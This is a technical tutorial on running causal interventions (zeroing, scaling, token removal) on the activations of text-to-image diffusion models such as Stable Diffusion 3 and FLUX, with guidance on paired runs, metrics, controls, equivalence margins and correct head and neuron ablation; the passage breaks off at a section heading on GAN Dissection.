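# Zeroing, scaling and token removal inside image generators: how to run causal interventions on activations and read the results

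## What happens inside an image generator, and what an intervention changes

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image. Their developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network computes) of several versions, so outsiders can run those versions and change what happens inside them.

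Researchers use that access to find out what individual parts of the network do. While the model generates an image, they change the numbers that one part passes on, called its activations, and compare the result with the image the model makes without the change. Such a change, made with the weights, prompt and random seed held fixed, is called an intervention. The method goes back at least to *GAN Dissection*, a 2018 study of an older type of generator. If the image changes, the altered part had some effect on it. What else a researcher can conclude depends on exactly what the intervention changed, and working that out requires knowing the network's parts.

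### From prompt to picture

A text encoder, usually a pretrained language model, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a vector. The image generator receives these vectors, called conditioning tokens, instead of the words. Some models add another vector that summarises the whole prompt.

On the image side, the model works with a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder that shrinks pictures to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and ran the diffusion process on that grid to save computation. Generation begins with a latent of pure noise. At each denoising step, the network receives the current latent, the conditioning tokens and the timestep (a number that gives the noise level), and predicts the noise. A sampler, a formula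 with no learned parts, uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. After the last step, a decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass.

Newer models predict a slightly different quantity. In Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe, the noisy latent at time t is a straight mixture of the clean latent x₀ and noise ε:

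z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The network predicts the velocity ε − x₀, and the simplest sampler subtracts a small multiple of it from the latent at each step.

The network runs at every step with the same weights. In a 28-step generation, block 12 runs 28 times, so "switching off block 12" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the steps. A change made at step 3 also alters the latent that steps 4 to 28 receive, so the final image reflects both the change and its effects on those steps.

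### Attention, the residual stream and modulation

The network is a stack of blocks. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) built it as a transformer, the architecture also used in language models. They cut the latent into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, called an image token. In FLUX, the autoencoder shrinks a 1024×1024 picture eightfold in each direction and patching halves each side again, which leaves 64×64 = 4096 image tokens (*FreeFlux*, 2025).

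Every token has a running state called the residual stream. Each block computes an update from the current state, adds it to that state, and passes the sum to the next block. Most of the update comes from an attention layer and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons in later experiments. Only attention moves information between tokens, because the other modules process each token separately, as *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out.

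Attention works as follows. Learned matrices turn each token's state into a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the vector length d. The softmax then exponentiates a token's scores and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

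Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Queries and keys determine how much information each token receives from each of the others, and values determine the content of that information. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses this division to control image edits by rescaling keys and values separately. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 38 layers with 38 heads each, according to *DiT-Reward* (2026).

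Removing a token and zeroing it are different operations because the attention weights must sum to one. For example, if an image token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "red", "cube" and "sphere", the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Deleting "red" from the sequence raises the weights of "cube" and "sphere" to 0.73 and 0.27. Setting the key of "red" to zero lowers its score to 0, but it still gets a weight of 0.21.

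Before each module the block normalises the state and adjusts it to the noise level. *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026) writes out the equations; with g for the gate, the attention half of a block is

h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ LN(h) + β
h′ = h + g ⊙ Attn(h̃)

where LN is layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard mean and spread, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The MLP half has the same form. A small side network computes the scale γ, the shift β and the gate g from the timestep, and in text-to-image models usually from the prompt summary as well. Peebles and Xie set the gates to zero at the start of training, so that each block began by passing its input on unchanged.

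In these equations, the gate g already multiplies the attention module's output, so halving that output has the same effect as halving g. Doubling the input h just before the block, however, leaves h̃ and everything this attention layer computes from it almost unchanged, because layer normalisation divides out a vector's length. The update in the sum h + g ⊙ Attn(h̃) is then half as large relative to the state.

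### Two architectures

Most experiments use one of two designs. The older is the U-Net of the first Stable Diffusion models, a network of convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring positions) that lowers the resolution of its features and then raises it again. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives its size as about 860 million parameters, with attention at three resolution levels. Text enters through cross-attention, where the queries come from image features and the keys and values come from the text encoder's output. Each cross-attention layer has its own matrices, but all of them read the same text vectors at every step, so replacing a vector in the text encoder's output changes it for every layer.

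The MMDiT of Esser and colleagues is a diffusion transformer with joint attention. It keeps separate weights for text and image tokens, but joins the two sequences for attention and splits them again afterwards. All tokens can therefore attend to one another, and *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that both streams change throughout the network. By block 20, the vector at the position of "red" differs from the text encoder's output because it has taken in information from the image.

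FLUX.1 is a variant of this design. *ReFlex* (2025) reports that it has 19 double-stream blocks, where text and image tokens have separate weights, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, where they share weights. In the double-stream blocks, the two streams interact only in the attention layer. But text also affects the model through the modulation parameters, which *DifFRACT* (2026) notes depend on both the timestep and a pooled embedding of the prompt from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Blanking every conditioning token in FLUX therefore leaves the pooled embedding in place.

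According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image keeps the MMDiT and conditions it on the last-layer hidden states of a chat model, Qwen2.5-VL. The chat model receives the prompt inside a fixed system message. *i1* (2026), which copies the procedure, discards the system message's vectors after encoding. But template tokens that follow the prompt can stay in the conditioning, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies these tokens. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) again describes an MMDiT, now with Qwen3-VL as the encoder.

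### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that simply follows its own prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, corrected this by running the network twice per step, once with the condition c and once with an empty condition ∅, and extrapolating from the second prediction through the first. In the notation of Peebles and Xie:

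ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅))

With s = 0 the prompt has no influence, and with s = 1 the model samples normally. Values above 1 can bring the picture closer to the prompt but reduce variety, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)ε(z, c) − wε(z, ∅), where w = s − 1, so "guidance 1" can mean s = 1 or s = 2 depending on a paper's convention.

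The second pass works only if the network was also trained with the empty condition. Peebles and Xie occasionally replaced the class label with a learned null vector during training. In the runs that compared training formulations, Esser and colleagues set the output of each of their three text encoders to zero independently with probability 46.4%, so about one training step in ten had no text at all.

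Guidance can also multiply the effect of an intervention. If a change inside the network shifts the prediction with the prompt by δ and the researcher leaves the other pass alone, the guided prediction shifts by sδ, or 5δ at s = 5. If the change shifts both passes by the same δ, the guided prediction shifts by only δ, because sδ + (1 − s)δ = δ. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported effect size unless they know which pass or passes the intervention changed.

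### One formula for the interventions

Let a be any activation in the network: the output of a head, the update of a block, a text vector. An intervention replaces it with

a′ = (1 − m)a + m(αa + (1 − α)r)

The mask m is 1 for the modules, tokens and denoising steps where the intervention applies, and 0 elsewhere. The scaling factor α is the share of the original activation a that is kept, and r is the value that replaces the rest. The formula therefore returns αa + (1 − α)r where m = 1 and leaves a unchanged where m = 0.

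| Intervention | Where m = 1 | α | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | chosen module, all steps | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | chosen module, all steps | 0 | average of a over reference inputs |
| Partial scaling | chosen module, all steps | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Amplification | chosen module, all steps | above 1 | 0 |
| Time-restricted silencing | chosen module, steps inside the time window | 0 | 0 |
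| Token-restricted ablation | chosen text tokens | 0 | 0, or the vector of a neutral token |
| Transfer from another run | chosen module | 0 | the same activation in a second generation |

*ReFlex*, an example of the last row, records features while the model generates one picture and injects them into the generation of another. *TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the amplification row, but only on chosen text tokens and blocks, with α = 1.5 by default. Its preliminary analysis also tests one block at a time by zeroing its text states, doubling them, or skipping the block. In *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, the user sets an intervention type (scaling, zeroing or corruption), a strength and a timestep schedule, which are roughly the same choices under other names.

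The same formula gives the guidance rule when a is the prediction with the prompt, r is the prediction without it, and α is s. Guidance is therefore a form of amplification that extrapolates away from the promptless prediction rather than from zero, as plain amplification does.

The formula doesn't specify what a is, and papers can be vague about it. If a is the update that a block adds to the residual stream, zeroing it bypasses the block, and the input passes on unchanged. If a is the residual stream after the addition, zeroing it also erases everything the earlier blocks have added. Either could be called "zeroing block 12". Deleting a token outright, as in the softmax example, fits the formula only if a is the attention score and r is minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero.

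### One step with "a red cube on a blue sphere"

In Stable Diffusion 3, as Esser and colleagues describe it, two CLIP encoders and a third encoder, T5, process the prompt. The CLIP outputs, joined side by side, supply 77 vectors and T5 supplies another 77, so the conditioning has 154 positions, most of them padding for a prompt of seven words. "Red" appears in both halves, so a researcher who wants to remove it at this first site has to replace it twice. The encoders may still have mixed some information about "red" into the vectors for "cube", which comes later in the sentence. The pooled CLIP output, a vector of 2048 numbers that summarizes the whole prompt, has to be edited separately.

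The noisy latent is another site. By this step it may already contain a rough red shape, in which case removing the text is too late to prevent the colour. A side network computes γ, β and g from the summary and the timestep, and changing these parameters affects every token in a stream at once.

The 154 text tokens and 4096 image tokens then enter the first block. A researcher can replace a token's whole state at the block's input, or only its query, key or value. Zeroing the text states at the input generally doesn't zero their keys and values. The normalised zero vector is still zero, but the modulation adds a shift, β, and the keys and values are computed from that. The attention layer then adds its output to the text states, so they generally don't stay at zero either.

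Inside attention, each head computes a 4250-by-4250 table of scores. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* divides this table into four regions: text attending to text, text attending to image, image attending to text, and image attending to image. Setting the two "red" columns to minus infinity in the image-attending-to-text region stops the image from getting information directly from "red" in this block. The token "cube" can still attend to "red" in the text-attending-to-text region, and the image can then get the colour from "cube" in the next block.

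Later in the computation, one can scale the output of a single attention head, the whole attention output, a single MLP neuron, or the block's complete update. Every later block has the same sites. After the last block, one can intervene on the velocity computed with the prompt, the velocity computed without it, their guided combination, or the new latent. One can also intervene on the decoder, which runs only after the last sampling step.

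Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 38 layers with 38 heads each, so a 28-step run gives 40,432 combinations of head and step to test, before choosing tokens, α or r.

### Attention maps and weight edits

Mapping attention weights is easy to confuse with intervention, but recording the weights does not change the picture the model generates. The map is laid over the picture and highlights, for example, the region with high weights for "cube". Li and colleagues print such maps to show that phrases match regions. Prakash and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, which locates where a prompt word appears in the picture, from patching and ablation, which test what a component contributes. A high weight shows that a large share of some value went into an average. If that value is close to zero, or a later module cancels it, it may have no effect on the picture. Maps are useful for choosing where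 to intervene, and they take much less computation than trying every site.

The other method changes the weights. Esser and colleagues tuned their finished models to human preferences by adding small matrices to all linear layers and training these matrices for a few thousand iterations. The tuned model behaves differently for every prompt until someone removes the matrices, whereas an intervention ends with the run.

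Zeroing the weights through which a head writes its output into the residual stream produces exactly the same images as zero-ablating that head for all tokens at all steps. Unlike the ablation, the weight edit cannot be limited to steps 5 to 10 or to the token "red", because the model uses the same weights at every step and for every token in a stream.

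## Setting up paired runs, measures and controls

Almost any change to a generator's activations alters the picture a little, so a difference between two pictures is weak evidence by itself about the part that was switched off. Whether the difference supports a claim depends on what the researcher sets before the final run: the claim itself, the prompts and seeds, the measures and controls, and the smallest effect that counts.

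The claim "head 7 of block 12 matters for colour" is too vague to test. A testable version is that zeroing this head at all 28 steps lowers the share of pictures with correct object colours by at least three percentage points more than zeroing other heads in the same block does. If the claim is that the head affects colour specifically, the researcher also has to measure something else, such as whether object counts are correct, and show that zeroing the head harms accuracy on that measure less. A claim that the head is unnecessary needs evidence that the effect of zeroing it is too small to matter.

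A search through many heads needs one set of prompts for picking candidates and another for testing them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 1,444 heads, and if none of them had any effect, about 72 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level.

### Fixing prompts and seeds

In a paired run, the two generations share the prompt, seed, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and that noise has to match as well. Wu and Summa (2026) used this design in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* to mask heavily attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3. Each of their 553 prompts had its own seed, which stayed the same in every condition. They also generated 100 pictures with their modified attention code installed but switched off, and these matched the originals pixel for pixel. This no-op check takes little compute and rules out the possibility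 that the new code changes the pictures by itself.

Pairing helps because some prompts and seeds score badly with or without the intervention, and subtraction cancels what the two pictures have in common. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across prompts, assumed equal in both conditions, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores of a pair. Then

Var(difference) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

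In an invented example with 553 prompts and σ = 0.03, unpaired runs have ρ = 0, so the standard error of the mean difference is √(2 × 0.03² / 553), or about 0.0018. Pairing raises ρ to 0.8 and lowers the standard error to √(2 × 0.03² × 0.2 / 553), or about 0.0008. Unpaired runs would need five times as many prompts, 2,765 per condition, to reach the same precision.

The correlation ρ depends on the intervention. If an intervention rearranges the whole picture at the first step, the two pictures have little in common, so ρ falls and pairing helps less. The researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ, because the standard deviation of the 553 differences already reflects it.

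More seeds per prompt reduce the noise further. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates the noise in a benchmark score based on one image per prompt by treating two slightly perturbed evaluation runs as independent, so that the variance of their difference is 2σ². The estimate is about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four seeds halves these figures. But four images of one prompt don't count as four prompts, so the researcher should average their scores before computing the standard error across prompts.

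### Which guidance branch to edit

Under classifier-free guidance, a shift δ in the prompted branch alone becomes 7.5δ at a guidance scale of s = 7.5, while the same shift in both branches stays δ. A shift in the promptless branch alone becomes −6.5δ, so it pushes the picture the opposite way. If an intervention shifts the prompted prediction by δ₁ and the promptless one by δ₀, the guided prediction shifts by

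δ₀ + s(δ₁ − δ₀)

Guidance therefore multiplies only the difference between the two shifts.

The choice of branch is easy to get wrong in code. Many pipelines put both predictions through the network in one batch, and a change to a module then affects both unless the code selects one half. Removing a prompt token, by contrast, affects only the prompted branch, because the promptless pass never reads that token. A comparison of "removing the token" with "removing the head" can therefore give the token up to 7.5 times the amplification at each step. (The final pictures needn't differ by that factor, since every later step responds to the altered latent.)

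Researchers can edit both branches to test what a module does in the generator as a whole, or only the prompted branch to test how the prompt takes effect. Editing only the prompted branch is suitable if they report this and repeat the test at a guidance scale of s = 1, where the promptless branch has no effect on the output. This choice doesn't arise in normal use of FLUX.1-dev, which takes the guidance scale as an input and runs once per step.

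The guidance scale also affects the reported size of an effect. Wu and Summa ran one intervention at three scales and measured LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. The scores were 0.07 at scale 3, 0.19 at 7.5 and 0.31 at 12, almost proportional to the scale. They don't report which branch they edited. The pattern would fit an edit to the prompted branch alone or one that shifts the two branches unequally, and LPIPS need not grow in proportion to the shift.

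### Choosing measures

The available measures compare different things:

| Measure | Compares | Responds to | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | picture and prompt | overall subject | counts, positions, which colour belongs to which object |
| LPIPS | two pictures | visible differences, position by position | whether the change is for the better |
| DINO similarity | two pictures | loss or replacement of objects, changed composition | fit to the prompt, some fine detail |
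| FID | two sets of pictures | shifts in the whole distribution | what happened to any one pair |
| GenEval | picture and a list of required objects | presence, number, colour, position | image quality, style, objects outside its vocabulary |
| T2I-CompBench | picture and prompt | colour, shape, texture, relations, number | image quality |
| Learned preference scores | picture and prompt | general appeal | the reason for a change |
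| SSCD | picture and a suspected original | near-copies of a particular image | copied style, fit to the prompt |

CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared it and 11 other measures with human scores for 2,400 pictures. CLIP score's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.54 for texture, 0.28 for colour and 0.22 for the number of objects. DA Score, which uses a visual question-answering model to check each object's attributes, reached 0.77 for colour. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods from the same period, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer generators. Still, an unchanged CLIP score is weak evidence that a red cube is still red after an intervention. CLIP scores also cluster between 0.25 and 0.5, which is one reason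 reported changes are so small.

LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained vision network and adds up the differences between their features at each position. If the red cube moves from left to right, LPIPS is high even though the picture fits the prompt as well as before. Wu and Summa report a case like this, where LPIPS changed but CLIP score did not. DINO similarity compares one summary vector per picture, taken from a vision network trained without labels, and is generally less sensitive than LPIPS to small shifts in position.

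FID fits a normal distribution to the features of each set of pictures and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

from the two means and covariances. It ignores the pairing, and with few pictures it is large even when nothing has changed. In a calibration with 100 Stable Diffusion 3 pictures per set, Wu and Summa got an FID of about 115 from a change of seed alone. Both sets come from the same distribution, so with unlimited pictures the value would be zero. Changing the guidance scale by one, with the seeds held fixed, gave only 54 to 58. An FID between normal and altered pictures therefore needs a seed-change baseline with the same number of pictures.

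SSCD compares vectors from a network trained to recognise edited copies of an image. It is suited to testing whether a module helps reproduce a training image, but the researcher needs that training image. An intervention that ruins the generated image also lowers the SSCD score, so a lower score indicates less copying only if image quality is maintained.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

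GenEval has 553 prompts and checks each picture with an object detector. It uses CLIP to identify colours and compares the detector's bounding boxes to judge positions. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human annotations to test it on eight generators. It scored newer models too low:

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
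| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the detector, which was trained on older photographs and performs poorly on newer models' pictures. *EPIC* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In its audit, GPT-5.5 judged 190 pictures correct out of 227 that GenEval had failed. The audit used a model instead of people as the judge. It also covered only the failures, so it doesn't estimate how often GenEval passes a wrong picture.

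A constant detector error would mostly cancel in a paired comparison, but an error that differs between the two conditions can distort the result. If an ablation makes the generator draw tables from an unusual angle, the detector may miss more of them, and the score falls although the tables are still there. Only prompts whose result flips affect the difference, so a person can check them by hand. If 20 prompts change from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass, the score falls by 12 out of 553, or 2.2 percentage points, and looking through all 28 pairs takes a few minutes.

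Vision-language models (chat models that accept pictures) are now commonly used to judge images, usually by answering a list of yes/no questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, compared several with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 pictures, and the best agreed on 93.0%. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement with the majority of three annotators on 365 questions. On 117 questions that required outside evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it had the evidence.

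Suppose such a judge is wrong on 7% of questions in both conditions, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A true fall of 10 points then appears as 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.07) = 8.6 points. That error is tolerable, but ablated pictures often contain smears and broken shapes, and *DynEval* (2026) shows that GenEval and DPG-Bench, another prompt-following benchmark, often give high scores to distorted pictures that people rate low. Ablation studies should therefore also have people rate a sample of the altered pictures.

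Learned preference scores such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward predict which of two pictures people would choose. They reward visual appeal as well as prompt-following. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to maximise one of them, HPSv3. The score rose by 33% while their measure of prompt-following fell by roughly 14%. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can exploit such scores through brightness, contrast or saturation. An intervention that makes pictures more vivid could raise the score in the same way.

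HPSv2 scores also call for caution because HPSv2 was trained on pairs made by different generators, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) explains, whereas the two pictures in an ablation experiment come from the same generator and may differ only slightly. *HPSv3++* (2026) tested scorers on pairs in which Qwen-Image had made both pictures. CLIP scored the picture that people preferred higher in 52% of pairs for looks and 56% for prompt-following, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 did so in 75% and 73%. These figures may overstate HPSv3's accuracy, because the dataset's makers discarded a pair when both HPSv3 and a second automatic judge disagreed with the human label.

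### Floors and ceilings

The baseline score must also leave enough room for the change an intervention is expected to cause. Human raters judged that Qwen-Image satisfies 92.4% of GenEval prompts, so amplifying a module can raise that score by at most 7.6 points. On the harder GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues built with prompts of up to ten requirements, Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets 2.5% of prompts entirely right, so switching off even an important module can lower that score by at most 2.5 points.

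Soft-TIFA gives a finer measure than passing or failing the whole picture. It turns each requirement into a question and records the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer. The average over requirements can fall when a cube becomes less clearly red, even if the picture as a whole still passes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 33.7% when humans judge each requirement separately, so an ablation has room to lower the score.

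### Controls

Even a clear effect may come from disturbing the network in general rather than from losing one part's contribution. A control makes a comparable disturbance elsewhere, and the choice of control determines which alternative explanation it can rule out.

The damage an ablation does can differ greatly between early and late layers. Randomly chosen control heads should therefore come from the same layers as the candidate heads, in the same numbers, and exclude the candidates themselves.

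*Equal token counts.* If the intervention masks five tokens, the control masks five random ones. Matching the count is harder when each head has its own target token, because 24 heads could mask anywhere from 1 to 24 different tokens. In their comparison with random masking, Wu and Summa avoided this problem by masking the same tokens in all heads of the layer. The control tokens must also be of the same kind. In a sequence of 4096 image tokens and 154 text tokens, a random draw picks an image token 96% of the time, so it would be a poor control for removing a text token.

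*Norm-matched noise.* Let d = a′ − a be the change that the intervention makes to an activation. The control adds a random vector n, rescaled to the same length:

a + ‖d‖ · n / ‖n‖

Replacing the intervention's change with random noise of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. The lengths have to match at every token and step, because noise matched only on average could be concentrated where the real intervention did little. A trained network may also be unusually insensitive to random directions, so a stricter control uses the change d recorded with an unrelated prompt, rescaled in the same way.

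*The opposite sign.* If the intervention adds d, the control subtracts it. For zero ablation d is −a, so the opposite is doubling the activation. When a module pushes the picture in a definite direction, say towards red, the two runs should change redness in opposite directions. If both lower the score, general damage is the likelier explanation. Writing E(d) for the measured effect, the researcher can separate the two parts:

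directional part = (E(d) − E(−d)) / 2
common part = (E(d) + E(−d)) / 2

If two opposite interventions change redness by +0.10 and −0.08, the directional part of the effect is 0.09 (half the difference) and the common part is 0.01 (half the sum). If both change it by −0.06, the directional part is zero. This comparison requires a measure that can rise or fall, so LPIPS is unsuitable because any change makes it positive.

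### A case of method: auditing head ablation on GPT-2

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. It audits ablations in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Its findings about particular heads don't apply to image generators, but the errors it covers can occur in any transformer. Huang started with existing code that zeroed activations in the wrong place. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

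The correct cut zeroes the slice before the output matrix. On a task where the model had to repeat a four-word sequence, the two versions' effects for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang then added automatic tests to check that the correct cut zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the cut restores the original output exactly. In an MMDiT, the text and image streams have separate output matrices, so zeroing a head for all tokens takes two cuts.

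In the audit, GPT-2 answered 0.0% of a set of addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the repetition task, where an ablation could make the right answer much less probable while the model still gave it. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could change in both tasks.

For the main test, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 repetition examples and measured them on 100 new ones. Zeroing a single one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer. No control set had as large an average effect as the chosen five. If k of B control sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which is about 0.001 here for each type of control.

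The evidence supports a repeatable effect for the five heads, larger than that of other heads, but leaves open whether it is specific to repetition. Their effect on repetition exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random sets, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 78 times in 1,000 (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The same procedure did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model (p = 0.001).

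The 1,000 control sets required almost no extra computation, because Huang had already measured every head and only had to recombine the results. The whole analysis took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. Measuring all 1,444 heads of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on 553 prompts would require generating 798,532 images. An image experiment may therefore have to use only a few control sets, which limits how small its p-value can be. With 19 control sets, the formula gives a minimum of 1/20, or 0.05.

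### The smallest effect that counts

"No significant change" means only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large effect, especially if the researcher tested few prompts. To claim that an intervention makes no practical difference, the researcher has to name an equivalence margin, the largest change that would still be negligible, and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it.

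Wu and Summa set a margin of 0.002 in CLIP score. Their results include several of the possible outcomes:

| Masked tokens | Prompts | 95% interval for the change in CLIP score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| top token, one layer | 553 | −0.0017 to +0.0007 | 0.44 |
| top token, three layers | 553 | −0.0001 to +0.0020 | 0.08 |
| top five tokens, one layer | 553 | +0.0003 to +0.0020 | 0.01 |
| top 50 tokens, one layer | 64 | −0.0080 to +0.0040 | 1.00 |

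The first interval lies inside the margin, which supports equivalence on this measure. The second just reaches the margin. The third excludes zero, so the change is statistically significant, but it is at most about as large as the margin. The last has the highest p-value (after a correction for multiple tests) but gives the weakest support for equivalence, because it includes a fall four times as large as the margin. Wu and Summa count it as evidence that CLIP score is robust because the interval includes zero. That standard makes robustness easier to claim from a smaller experiment, since its wider interval is more likely to include zero.

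Sometimes an experiment can establish equivalence only if its runs are paired. In the invented example, a 95% interval extends about 0.0016 to either side of the mean with pairing and 0.0035 without it. With an equivalence margin of 0.002, the unpaired experiment couldn't establish equivalence even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

The margin needs a justification. Wu and Summa based theirs on how much the score varies with the seed and on the uncertainty at 553 prompts. This describes what the experiment can detect, not what would matter to someone looking at the pictures. A researcher can connect the two by measuring a known failure, such as generating pictures for "a blue cube on a red sphere" and scoring them against "a red cube on a blue sphere", then repeating this for other prompts. If swapping the colours lowers the CLIP score by 0.01 on average, an intervention that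 swapped them in one picture out of five and left the rest alone would lower the mean by 0.002, exactly the margin.

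## Turning off a block, a head or a neuron

Researchers switch off part of a generator by setting some of its activations to zero. Moving the zeroing code by one line can change what it removes, so anyone describing an ablation has to state exactly where they zeroed the activations.

### Cutting a residual block

If h is the state that enters a block and F(h) the update that the block adds, the state after L blocks is

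h_L = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + F_L(h_{L−1})

Bypassing block L removes only the last term of this sum, while zeroing the state h_L removes every term.

Zeroing an update amounts to a bypass only if F covers all that the block adds. A standard diffusion transformer block adds two updates, A from the attention layer and M from the MLP (both with their normalisation and gates):

h′ = h + A(h)
h″ = h′ + M(h′)

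| Cut | State after the block | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the attention update | h + M(h) | what attention added, and the MLP's response to it |
| Zero the MLP update | h + A(h) | what the MLP added |
| Bypass the block | h | both updates |
| Zero the state | 0 | both updates and everything before them |

In an MMDiT, a full bypass leaves both the text states and the image states unchanged. If the code zeroes only the image update, attention in this block still moves information from the image tokens to the text tokens, and attention in the next block can move it back.

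### Skip connections in a U-Net

In a U-Net, early features reach the later layers by two routes. The half of the network that lowers the resolution saves copies of its features, and the half that raises it again joins each copy to its own features at the same resolution. If u is the state arriving from below and s is the saved copy, the next convolution computes

W_u u + W_s s

Zeroing u leaves W_s s in place, so the later layers still receive a good deal of information about the picture even if we erase the whole state at the bottom of the U-Net.

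The order of operations in the code also matters, because a change made before the network saves its copy affects both routes, while a change made afterwards affects only u. Some U-Net blocks change the number of channels, so their shortcut applies a learned convolution S and their output is Sh + F(h). Bypassing such a block leaves Sh instead of h.

### Heads and neurons

Let o₁ to o_H be the outputs of a layer's H heads for one token, and W the layer's output matrix. If we cut W into H horizontal slices, one per head, the product becomes a sum:

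[o₁ o₂ … o_H] W = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + o_HW_H

Each term o_iW_i has the same width as the residual stream. Setting o_i to zero before the multiplication removes exactly that term and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged, because heads in the same layer don't take each other's outputs as input.

After the multiplication, each output channel combines the heads. Take two heads that each output one number, o₁ = 2 and o₂ = 3, with slices W₁ = (1, 1) and W₂ = (2, −1). Head 1 contributes (2, 2), head 2 contributes (6, −3), and the layer's output is (8, −1). Removing head 1 should give (6, −3). Zeroing the first output channel instead gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution. The GPT-2 code that Huang audited contained this mistake.

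In PyTorch, the usual library for such models, you can turn off a single head with a pre-hook on the output matrix. A pre-hook is a function that receives a module's input before the module runs, and here that input is the joined head outputs. FLUX has 24 heads with 128 numbers each, so zeroing positions 896 to 1023 turns off head 7, counting from zero.

The same algebra covers neurons. If n_j is the activation of hidden unit j and v_j is the matching row of the MLP's second matrix, then

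MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n_Kv_K + b

and zeroing n_j removes n_jv_j. The bias b stays. FLUX's single-stream blocks run attention and the MLP side by side and put head outputs and neurons through one shared output matrix. Separating attention from the MLP there requires a cut before this matrix, because zeroing its output removes both.

A search over neurons is much larger than one over heads. According to *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), one transformer block of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, has 10 MLP layers with 51,200 neurons in total. Surkov and colleagues ranked the neurons by absolute activation, because large negative values contribute as much as positive ones and a ranking by raw activation would miss half of the strong candidates. Researchers who silence neurons to stop a generator from copying its training images face the same search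 problem.

### GAN Dissection: forcing units off and on

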